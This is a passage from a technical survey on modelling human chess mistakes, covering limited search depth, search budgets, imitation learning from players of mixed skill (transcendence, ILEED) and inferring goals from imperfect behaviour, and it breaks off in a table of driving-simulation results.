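A player can notice that a knight is under attack and still lose it by not looking far enough ahead. The Boltzmann model can't represent this kind of mistake, because it doesn't account for how hard it is to work out a move's value.

Suppose a player in a level position is choosing between three moves. The first keeps the position level. The second leaves a knight where the opponent can take it at once, which loses 300 centipawns. The third wins a pawn, but the opponent wins back much more eight plies later, so it also loses 300 centipawns. With $\beta = 1$ per pawn, the Boltzmann model gives each mistake a probability of 4.5 percent, and any other $\beta$ would also make them equally likely. Yet most players would avoid the second move, and many would play the third.

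A player who looks only four plies ahead thinks the third move gains 100 centipawns. The table applies the Boltzmann formula to the values this player sees, then does the same for a player who looks far enough ahead four times out of five.

| Player | Keeps the balance | Loses 300 at once | Loses 300 after eight plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees every value correctly | 90.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Always stops after four plies | 26.5% | 1.3% | 72.1% |
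| Stops after four plies one time in five | 78.1% | 3.9% | 18.1% |

In the last row, the hidden mistake is more than four times as likely as the obvious one, although both are equally bad. In the second row, the hidden mistake is the most likely move, which would be impossible if the model used the true values.

Regan's base model has the same weakness. One of its axioms is that raising a move's value never makes a player less likely to choose it. Regan and Biswas doubted this axiom because it conflicts with the idea among chess players that weaker players prefer weaker moves.

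### Moves that look good at first

Tamal Biswas, then Regan's graduate student, looked for these hidden mistakes in the scores that an engine gives a move at successive depths. Regan (2015), in *Depth of Satisficing*, gives the example of a trap that Viswanathan Anand set for Kramnik in their 2008 world championship match. Kramnik made a capture with his knight. A beginner might reject the capture because Black's queen can take the knight. An experienced player would see that White's rook then attacks the queen and the black knight behind it, leaving White a pawn ahead. Stockfish 6 also scored the capture well at depths 9 to 14. At depth 15 it found the move Anand played 11 plies after the capture, which made a black pawn unstoppable.

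Biswas called such a change in score "swing". Good moves can swing too, looking poor until the engine searches deeply enough. Players rated about 2700 found the best move 70 percent of the time when it had little upward swing (0 to 1 on Biswas's measure), but only 30 percent of the time when it had a lot (4 to 5).

Biswas and Regan also used swing to estimate how deep players search. If the engine ranks the move played first through depth 14 but rates it a mistake at depth 15, they assume the player looked no deeper than 14. They call this the depth of satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that seems good enough. Many mistakes are not the engine's first choice at any depth. To include them, they averaged the scores of the moves played and, separately, of the best moves at each depth, and found where the two averages crossed.

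The data came from more than 17,500 tournament games from 2010 to 2014, with about 1.08 million moves. The crossing point rose steadily with rating, from near zero for the weakest players to barely above 10 plies for the best. It was deeper on moves 9 to 25 than on moves 26 to 40, when players are often short of time.

Players' mistakes alone show much about their strength, but the crossing point shows which mistakes players still make, not necessarily how far ahead they looked. A strong player who rejects simple blunders on sight, without calculating, would also make only the deeper mistakes. Engines also search selectively, so a ten-ply engine search is not equivalent to a person looking ten plies ahead.

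Regan had first tried a more direct approach, in which a player looks to a random depth on each move. If $w_j$ is the chance of looking to depth $j$ and $\delta_{i,j}$ is the scaled loss of move $i$ at that depth, the move's share becomes

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_j \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\delta_{i,j}}{s}\right)^c\right)$$

This didn't work because many different settings fitted about equally well, and the average depth often drifted towards zero, however good the players were. Regan concluded that features of the position affect when a player is satisfied and stops looking, so depth is not mainly a property of the person.

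*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* supports this view with a task in which people collected gems. The minimum planning depth required ranged from one to eight steps, depending on the problem. For each group of problems, people's initial plans best matched those of a simulated planner that looked exactly as far ahead as necessary.

### A search budget for each decision

Jacob and colleagues returned to random depth in their 2023 paper on latent inference budgets. In their model, a person draws a search budget for each decision, plans until it runs out and then chooses an action. An observer can't see the budget, so the model adds up the probabilities for every possible budget $b$:

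$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b p(b \mid \eta)\,\pi(a \mid s, R, b)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s, R, b)$ is the probability that a planner with budget $b$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\eta$ determines how often a person or group has each budget. The last row of the opening table is such a sum with two budgets. The fitting procedure can estimate $R$ and $\eta$ together by searching for the values that make the observed actions most probable.

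If the planner had to start again for every budget, covering budgets of 1 to 100 steps would take $1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5{,}050$ steps per decision. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which improve their answer with each step and can stop after any of them. One run of 100 steps includes all the shorter budgets, so the program only has to record the action probabilities after each step.

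The first test of the model used simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different reward. The agents' budgets let them look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44 percent of their actions, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model, and it recovered their budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's estimates of $\beta$ hardly differed between agents.

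The test favoured the budget model, because the agents used the same planner that the model assumes. The 20 percent is also hard to interpret, because the agents could move in only four directions and random guessing should be right about 25 percent of the time. Either the Boltzmann model fitted very badly or the measure was stricter than it sounds. The maze result therefore shows that the method can recover budgets when its assumptions are true, but not that those assumptions describe people.

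Jacob and colleagues compared the budget model with the Boltzmann model on real people playing a game where one player describes a colour and the other picks it out from three. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about what the other player would understand. With players grouped by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0 percent of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9 percent. With games grouped by difficulty, the figures were 82.7 percent for the budget model and 83.5 percent for the Boltzmann model. The inferred budgets still made sense. They implied that the weakest pairs used words only literally and that stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener.

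### The chess experiment

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, the type of search AlphaZero uses. Each round follows one line of moves to a new position, estimates that position's value and updates the values of the moves that led there. The search can stop after any round, so the budget is the number of rounds.

They trained a small neural network on about 6 million Lichess moves from January 2019 to predict people's moves and estimate who would win. They then fitted the budgets to 50,000 moves from February 2019 and tested the model on 12,040 others. The players were rated 800–1000, 1400–1600 or 2000–2200, and the games ranged from under 30 seconds to 25 minutes or more.

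The first of the three baselines was the network without search, and the second always searched for 100 rounds. The third inferred how closely each group's search should follow the network's predictions of human moves, instead of how long the search should last.

| Model | Top-move accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network without search | 42.06% |
| 100 rounds of search | 43.64% |
| Inferred closeness to human moves, by player's rating | 43.77% |
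| Inferred budget, by player's rating | 44.17% |
| Inferred closeness, by opponent's rating | 43.84% |
| Inferred budget, by opponent's rating | 44.17% |
| Inferred closeness, by time control | 43.61% |
| Inferred budget, by time control | 44.15% |

The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, as one would expect if they measure thinking. The result for opponents is weak evidence, because chess sites usually pair players of similar strength.

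The budget model was only slightly more accurate than the third baseline. With players grouped by rating, the gain was 0.4 percentage points, or about 48 of the 12,040 moves. The model's accuracy was about the same however the players or games were grouped, so most of its advantage may come from averaging over several budgets, and very little from information about who was playing or how fast. None of the baselines was a Boltzmann model, so the experiment does not show that limited search predicts chess moves better than random noise does.

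### Why search sometimes makes predictions worse

These results seem to conflict with the earlier findings that shallow versions of Stockfish predict people's moves badly and that adding search to Maia made its predictions worse. If people's errors come from limited search, a limited search should predict them.

But a shallow engine has only the limit in common with a person. It considers moves that people would never think of, and judges the resulting positions by its own standards. In their earlier study of search around Maia's predictions, Jacob and colleagues kept the human elements and varied how much influence the search had. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest

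$$Q(a) + c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the move's estimated value so far, $\tau(a)$ is the probability that Maia gives it, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total for all moves. A large $c$ keeps the search close to Maia's predictions, and a small $c$ lets it follow the values. The table shows how often the search, with 50 rounds per move, matched people's moves.

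| Model and players | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |

At best, search added 1.1 points of accuracy for players rated 1900, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 0.2 for those rated 1100. With a standard error of about 0.1 on each figure, the gain at 1100 is barely detectable. Search with a small $c$ reduced accuracy at every level, most of all for the weakest players. The Maia researchers' search was probably tuned for strong play, which would explain much of the accuracy it lost.

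Search of this kind roughly maximises the expected result minus a penalty for departing from human play. Jacob and colleagues apply a similar penalty, of adjustable strength $\lambda$, in the board game Diplomacy. Under that version of the penalty, the best policy for fixed values is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is a Boltzmann model that starts from how often people play each move, instead of treating all moves alike. If people play one mistake 30 times as often as another of equal value, the model keeps it 30 times as likely at any $\lambda$. The human policy gives weight to tempting mistakes, and the search reduces the weight on some that players at that level would see through. Stronger players see through more of them, which fits both the larger gains at higher ratings and Zhang and colleagues' finding that adaptive search made Allie's predictions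 more accurate only from about 2300 upwards.

### Where looking deeper changes the answer

Carlson tested the value of search at the highest ratings by training two versions of Matilda on the same games, one with engine scores and one without. The scores lowered the log loss by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900, and by 9.6 percent above 3000. The largest gain, 41 percent, came when Maia-3's top prediction was a mistake of at least 100 centipawns and the person played Stockfish's top move.

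As in the comparison with Maia-3, the scores made the predictions worse when people did not play Stockfish's choice. One reason may be that Matilda receives only the scores from the end of the search. A move that falls into a trap but looks good for ten plies can have the same final score as a move that lets a piece be taken at once. Biswas's method keeps the scores from the earlier depths, which distinguish the two.

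Carlson's chess data can't show whether search helps predict weaker players, because blitz positions from players rated below 2800 had no engine scores. In the board game Go, the same design gave no gain for strong amateurs but lowered log loss by about 2 percent for professionals. The Go models learned from far fewer decisions than the chess models.

*Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) compared two middlegame positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In one, Stockfish chose the same move at depths 1 and 15. In the other, the deeper search found a move that raised the estimated chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

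Players made better moves in slower games, but only in the second position, where weaker players improved the most. A Boltzmann model in which more time simply raises $\beta$ predicts better moves in both positions. However, the study covers only two positions, and players choose the speed of their games, so those in slow games may differ from those in fast ones.

Stronger players also did better in the first position. Extra time didn't help there, and even the shallowest search found the best move, so limited depth can't easily explain the weaker players' errors.

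A move shows how far someone looked ahead only when looking further would change the choice. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, using simulated agents that planned one, two or three steps ahead. How well an observer could infer the number of steps depended on the task, and no single task was best for every purpose. If two groups of chess players face different positions, a difference in their inferred search budgets may therefore be partly due to the positions.

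### Practice, attention and habit

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) separated search from other sources of error in a simpler game than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The paper's model of human play scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and then searches the most promising continuations. It also leaves out some patterns at random to represent lapses of attention.

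Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their ratings rose by about 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 points of this and fewer oversights for 46. The players' judgement of positions did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning also became deeper with practice and oversights fell, but judgement improved too, perhaps because it was worse to begin with.

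In another experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues limited players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated planning depth rose with the time allowed, but the players did not get stronger. In the model, this is because they overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper planning.

These experiments estimate depth by fitting a model, because nobody can observe a person's search directly. The estimates of four to six moves are higher than players report. The model often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and van Opheusden and colleagues got lower estimates when they made it stop earlier, but the estimates still increased with practice.

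Even a written-out search may not determine the move. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the lines that language models wrote out while playing, and concluded that the deeper parts of those lines did not affect the models' moves.

People new to a game seem to look very few moves ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play unfamiliar board games for the first time. The typical probability of the moves they played was about 1.7 times as high under a model that looked one move ahead as under one that searched about five moves deep. The deeper model also evaluated positions differently, so depth may not explain the whole difference. Later in the games, when fewer moves were available, deeper models predicted people's moves about as well as the one-move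 model.

Limited search can explain why a player chooses the third move in the opening example, whose harm appears only after eight plies. The second move loses a knight at once, so limited search explains it poorly unless the player looked at nothing beyond their own move. That mistake is more likely a lapse of attention, which van Opheusden and colleagues had to add to their model separately. Habits, such as a favourite opening or a rule of thumb that fails in some positions, also need a separate explanation. The chess models learn these habits from records of human play.

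## Learning strong play from players of mixed skill

A network that imitates people also copies their mistakes, but it can play better than they do if its method of choosing moves cancels out mistakes that differ from player to player.

### Averaging three players

Suppose three players each face the same two positions many times. Each position has one good move and three mistakes, A, B and C. The strongest player finds the good move 60 percent of the time, and the other two find it 40 percent of the time. In the first position each player favours a different mistake, while in the second all three favour mistake A. A network that imitates the group perfectly, without knowing which player made each move, learns the average of their probabilities.

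| Position | Good move | Mistake A | Mistake B | Mistake C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different mistakes | 46.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Same mistake | 46.7% | 53.3% | 0% | 0% |

If the network picks moves at random with these probabilities, it finds the good move less often than the strongest player does. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that this always happens (they are a different group from the one that built Allie). If $k$ players contribute equally to the data in every position, a perfect imitator's expected reward $R$ is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's:

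$$R(\text{imitator}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player } i) \le \max_i R(\text{player } i)$$

But the network can also play its most probable move every time. It would then always play the good move in the first position, but in the second it would always make mistake A and do worse than any of the three players.

A setting called temperature, $\tau$, covers the cases in between. It changes each probability $p_i$ to

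$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and one close to 0 gives almost all the probability to the most probable move. At 0.5, the good move's probability rises to 69 percent in the first position but falls to 43 percent in the second.

Sampling at low temperature favors the good move when its average probability is higher than that of any single mistake. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, though the good move doesn't need a majority. Training on one player whose mistakes are random would also work, because no single mistake would come up often.

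### Training on weak players

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks called ChessFormer on Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained each network only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The network received the games as text, one character at a time, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. When playing, it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

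They rated each network from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, which they had rated in games against Maia. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. This put the network with a cap of 1000 about 450 to 500 points above the best players it had learned from, which corresponds to an average score of at least 0.93 per game against them. The network with a cap of 1500 did not surpass the best of its players at any temperature.

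Zhang and colleagues then examined 100 games played by the network with the 1000 cap. At each turn, they compared its low-temperature choice with 100 moves drawn at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 percent. It made little difference in most positions but added more than 5 percentage points in some, which is consistent with it mainly removing occasional blunders.

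The paper attributes the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In about 3,000 common positions per group, the variety of moves fell as the cap rose. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only three groups and mostly from openings and endgames. The measure also counts a choice between two good moves as diversity. Both of the successful networks stopped near 1500, so that may simply be the limit for a network of this size without being given the board position. Training the same network on games by much stronger players would show whether it is.

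Maia, which takes the board position as input, shows a similar pattern. Jacob and colleagues estimate that the weakest version outplays the people it imitates, but the strongest usually doesn't. Limited search could be part of the reason, because if most players at some level miss a reply eight plies away, averaging their moves won't reveal it.

Some human habits survive in Maia's choices. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) examined positions where Maia and the engine Leela recommended different moves, and found that Maia's were more often captures and checks, which people are known to favour. The paper also looked for the human tendency to overlook backward moves, but Maia recommended them about as often as Leela did.

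### Fictional facts

Zhang and colleagues also found that language models answered reading questions better at lower temperatures. They didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training data, so this result shows only that temperature matters.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They trained a small language model on the writing of 100 simulated experts, its only source for a set of fictional facts. Each expert knew 20 percent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. The trained model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about 20 percent at a temperature of 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the same correct answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

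Voting fails if the experts share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still learn the truth if the people who know a subject write more about it than the people who don't. In their second simulation, an expert who knows a share $s$ of a topic writes down each fact about it with probability

$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, someone who knows 90 percent of the topic writes 18 times as much about it as someone who knows 5 percent. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the ratio is less than 4. The model's accuracy rose with $\alpha$, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1 percent of the facts.

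Chess players specialise in this way in the opening, because they more often play the openings they have studied. They have much less control over which positions they face later.

Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. The model answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for simple shortcuts, and over 60 percent when it wrote out the intermediate step. The model was combining different experts' knowledge, which voting alone cannot do.

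### Estimating who is good at what

Another way to improve on the average is to rely more on the better players. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduced ILEED, a method that does this without ratings. It requires only a record of which demonstrator took each action.

ILEED gives each demonstrator $i$ a hidden vector of skills, $\omega_i$, and each state $s$ a vector of required skills, $f(s)$. In chess, a state is a position. The demonstrator's expertise in that state depends on the product of the two vectors:

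$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Expertise lies between 0 and 1 and determines how closely the demonstrator follows the best policy, $\pi^*$:

$$P_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. At $\rho = 1$ the demonstrator follows the best policy exactly, and at $\rho = 0$ every action is equally likely.

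The system must infer the best policy and the skills from the recorded actions. Training adjusts the policy, the demonstrators' skills and the required skills together to make those actions as probable as possible. If every $\rho$ is fixed at 1, this becomes ordinary imitation.

Beliaev and colleagues illustrate the method with three states, three actions and two demonstrators. The first state needs one skill, the third needs another, and the second needs both. Each cell below gives the probabilities of the three actions.

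| State | Best policy | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 | Ordinary imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

ILEED recovers the best policy in all three states. It infers that each demonstrator lacks one skill and has an expertise of only 1/7 in the state that depends on that skill.

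Recovery isn't always possible. If everyone chooses an action 60 percent of the time, they could be experts following a policy that uses it 60 percent of the time, or less skilled people trying to follow one that uses it 80 percent of the time. Beliaev and colleagues proved that the data identify the best policy if the required skills are already known and two conditions hold. The first is that each state's vector is a weighted sum of other states' vectors:

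$$f(s_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_k f(s_k)$$

Changing everyone's expertise in one state then forces changes in others. The second condition is that no such set of changes fits all the demonstrators. In other words, there are no constants $C_0, \dots, C_r$, with $C_0 \neq 1$, that satisfy

$$\sigma^{-1}\left(\frac{\rho_i(s_0)}{C_0}\right) = \sum_{k=1}^{r}\alpha_k\,\sigma^{-1}\left(\frac{\rho_i(s_k)}{C_k}\right)$$

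for every $i$. Each new demonstrator adds an equation, so a false solution becomes less likely as the group grows. The proof also assumes that every demonstrator sometimes visits every state, and that their errors really are uniformly random.

If errors are uniformly random, ordinary imitation already ranks the actions correctly, because the noise adds the same probability to each one. In the table, ordinary imitation and the best policy have the same most probable actions. With unlimited data, ILEED and ordinary imitation at low temperature would therefore choose the same move. But ILEED also recovers the correct probabilities, and it can give less weight to unreliable people when data are limited.

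ILEED's advantage over ordinary imitation can be large. In one simulation, each of three demonstrators had mastered one of three small tasks and acted almost randomly in the others. ILEED scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for ordinary imitation. The gain was smaller with real people controlling a robot arm. Over seven combinations of six operators' recordings, ILEED succeeded 66.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 61.6 percent for the strongest form of ordinary imitation. The two methods tied at 78.0 percent when both used all the recordings.

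### ILEED in chess endgames

Beliaev and colleagues also tried ILEED on chess positions with only kings and pawns. The positions came from about 10 million Lichess games played in 2019 by people rated 1000 to 2000. The researchers divided the players into five equal groups by rating and estimated each group's expertise. ILEED received neither the ratings nor the rules of chess.

| Group, weakest to strongest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
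|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated expertise | 0.9207 | 0.9274 | 0.9298 | 0.9328 | 0.9329 |

The groups are in the correct order, although the top two are almost tied. Taken literally, the figures mean that the weakest players chose at random on 7.9 percent of moves and the strongest on 6.7 percent. In the model, all their other moves, including any mistakes, come from the best policy.

Beliaev and colleagues then had Stockfish grade the moves that each method chose. Random moves lost an average of 12.30 pawns, ordinary imitation lost 4.00 and ILEED lost 3.27. The averages are high partly because a move that allowed a forced checkmate counted as −100 pawns. Beliaev and colleagues roughly estimate that ILEED allowed a forced checkmate on about 3 percent of moves and ordinary imitation on about 4 percent.

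ILEED therefore improved on ordinary imitation, but there is no sign that it outplayed the people it learned from. The paper doesn't report how much those players lost per move, and a program that loses more than three pawns per move is probably far weaker than they were. Beliaev and colleagues hadn't expected strong play, because chess is hard to learn without the rules.

### Nine players in the same trap

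People's mistakes in chess are concentrated on a few tempting moves rather than spread uniformly at random. In Regan's position from 911 games, 94 people chose the same mistaken rook move. If errors had been spread evenly over 30 legal moves, each inferior move would have been played about eight times.

To see how this affects ILEED, suppose ten players face a position with 20 legal moves. Nine always fall into the same trap, and the tenth always plays the good move. If ILEED estimated expertise from this position alone, it could explain the moves in two main ways:

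| Explanation | Expertise of the nine | Expertise of the tenth | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy plays the trap 90% of the time | 1 | 1 | −3.25 |
| Best policy always plays the trap | 1 | 0 | −3.00 |

The second explanation fits better, so ILEED would conclude that the only player who got it right was moving at random.

Evidence from other positions wouldn't solve this problem. Even if it had already set the nine players' expertise at 0.7 and the tenth's at 0.95, the best fit would still be a policy that plays the trap 90 percent of the time. Nine people moving at random would almost never agree on one move out of 20, so under the formula their agreement is plausible only if the trap is part of the best policy.

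ILEED can cope with careless slips spread over many moves and mistakes that differ from person to person, but not with a mistake more common than the good move. Its expertise score measures how closely someone follows the consensus, which is the same as skill only where the consensus is right.

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used simulated robots to test ILEED on errors that were not random. Each of six demonstrators mixed actions from a well-trained policy with actions from a poor one, and the share from the well-trained policy ranged from 10 to 90 percent. All six used the same poor policy. The table compares the average rewards for ordinary imitation, ILEED and the paper's own method, LEOS-IL.

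| Task | Ordinary imitation | ILEED | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 308 | 440 | 3,959 |

ILEED did no better overall than ordinary imitation. LEOS-IL did better than both, partly because it could practise in the simulator while they had only the recordings. Their results also became much worse late in training. At their best points, ILEED and ordinary imitation were within 6 percent of each other on every task.

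LEOS-IL uses the demonstrators' identities differently. It trains a classifier to guess who took each action, and uses the differences between people to sort the actions into two groups. In the main test, it estimated each demonstrator's share of good actions almost perfectly. But an expert has to label at least one action, because the recordings alone can't show which group is good. Pan and colleagues used five labels and found that one worked about as well.

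A single label was enough because all the errors came from one poor policy, which matches the method's assumption. Chess players have many different weaknesses, and the majority may be right in one position and wrong in the next, so a designer would need labels for many kinds of position.

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) avoids labels by making the demonstrations worse on purpose. The system imitates the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the imitation, and uses an initial estimate of the reward to measure how performance falls. It then learns a reward function that matches this decline and trains a new policy to maximise that reward. In three simulated robot tasks, the new policies scored 141 to 192 percent higher than the demonstrations. However, the system learns from the noise only that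 random actions are worse than the demonstrator's, so it would not detect a mistake that the demonstrator makes regularly.

### What a designer needs to record

The most basic requirement is a record of which demonstrator made each recording. When Beliaev and colleagues removed the demonstrators' identities in the three-task simulation, ILEED's score fell from 0.70 to 0.10, no better than ordinary imitation. A pseudonym is enough if it stays the same across a demonstrator's recordings.

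Different people also need to face the same or similar situations. If strong and weak players never reach the same positions, a difference between their moves may be due to the positions rather than their skill. Pan and colleagues warn that ILEED's estimates can become badly biased when demonstrators visit different states. In chess, few positions recur exactly after about move 15, so any method depends on how well its network recognises similar ones.

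Finally, a designer needs some evidence of quality other than how many people agree. In chess, this could come from an engine or, for positions with few pieces, a tablebase. Ratings can also help, because a move that becomes rarer as ratings rise is probably a mistake. Anderson and colleagues' skill-anomalous endgames are exceptions. For physical tasks, *SynIL* (2026) automatically scores demonstrations by their synergy, roughly how well the parts of a movement work together. It reports better imitation on several datasets, including recordings of real people.

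Expert checking is expensive, but some of it has to go to actions that almost no demonstrator disputes. Averaging can't remove a mistake that nearly all demonstrators make, and checking only the cases where they disagree would miss it, because a shared mistake looks like agreement.

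## Inferring what people want from flawed choices

A player moves a rook to a square where a pawn can take it, and gets nothing in return. The move is a blunder if the player is trying to win at ordinary chess, but it could be excellent in antichess, a variant in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. Watching more moves doesn't necessarily reveal the player's aim, because someone who keeps giving pieces away could be a terrible chess player or a good antichess player.

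Chess researchers avoid this problem by assuming that everyone is trying to win, as *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) does. For most human behaviour, researchers can't assume the goal in advance.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$:

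$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. More data can't help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

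Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the player wants nothing and moves by fixed habit. Another is that the player wants to make exactly the moves they make, and so never errs. Any program that generates a sensible explanation also determines the player's policy, and a few extra lines turn that policy into one of these absurd explanations, so a sensible explanation can never be much shorter than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that it will be longer, because it has to specify the strength of each of the player's biases.

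Simplicity also can't tell a goal from its opposite. The Boltzmann model shows why, because the probabilities stay the same if $\beta$ and all the values change sign:

$$\beta\, v(a) = (-\beta)(-v(a))$$

In the running example of four moves, a player with $\beta = 2$ who wants to win chooses the best move 51 percent of the time. A player with $\beta = -2$ who wants to lose chooses it equally often, because a negative $\beta$ means tending to pick whatever is worst for one's own goal. If the observer assumes that $\beta$ is $+2$ whatever the goal, a single best move is about 3,400 times as likely from someone who wants to win as from someone who wants to lose. This evidence about the player's goal depends entirely on assuming that people tend to act in favour of their own goals.

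Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They concern which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. Without any such assumptions, a system that acts on a person's behalf has no safe choice, because whatever it does, the person's behaviour fits some goal under which the system falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

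Knowing how a person reached a decision can help in inferring what they want. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. Alice takes the same action in both cases but uses different algorithms to choose it. Inferring her goal from the algorithm still requires assuming what each part of it represents.

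### When the assumed errors are the wrong kind

Most methods assume Boltzmann noise. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested what happens when people make other kinds of errors. They used simulated people because a real person's true reward function is unknown. A rational planner values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and the researchers changed this calculation in eight ways. The simulated people could choose noisily, overestimate their control over chance, be too optimistic or pessimistic, weigh losses differently from gains, or care only about the best moment. The other three were forms of short-sightedness: a fixed planning horizon, steep discounting and hyperbolic discounting, which favours immediate rewards especially strongly.

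The observer watched up to 30 actions in small random worlds and calculated the exact probability of each of 64 possible reward functions. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise harmed the inference far more than the differences between the biases did. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial probabilities.

In one of the paper's examples, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond those steps. Someone with Boltzmann noise would probably take that path only if the nearby reward were worth nearly as much as the distant one. Suppose an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise starts with even odds that the distant reward is much larger, and the model makes the walk 20 times as likely if it isn't. After one walk, the observer puts the probability that the distant reward is much larger at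 about 5 percent, and after two, at about 0.25 percent, even though it is. Similarly, an observer who ignored search depth might conclude that a chess player who falls for a trap values the pawn it offers more than the piece they lose by taking it.

Approximate models were often good enough. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or who confused a short horizon with steep discounting, usually did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise.

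When the observer's model was correct, a biased person could reveal more about their goals than a perfect one. Seven of the eight biases had this effect at some strength, all except loss aversion. Perfect behaviour is often the same for many different goals. A perfect player always chooses the better of two moves, whether the difference is a tenth of a pawn or a whole pawn. A player with $\beta = 2$ chooses it 55 percent of the time in the first case and 88 percent in the second. An observer who knows $\beta$ can therefore work out the difference in value from how often the player errs.

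Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. The last column shows the typical probability that the observer gave to the true reward function, calculated from the log loss.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

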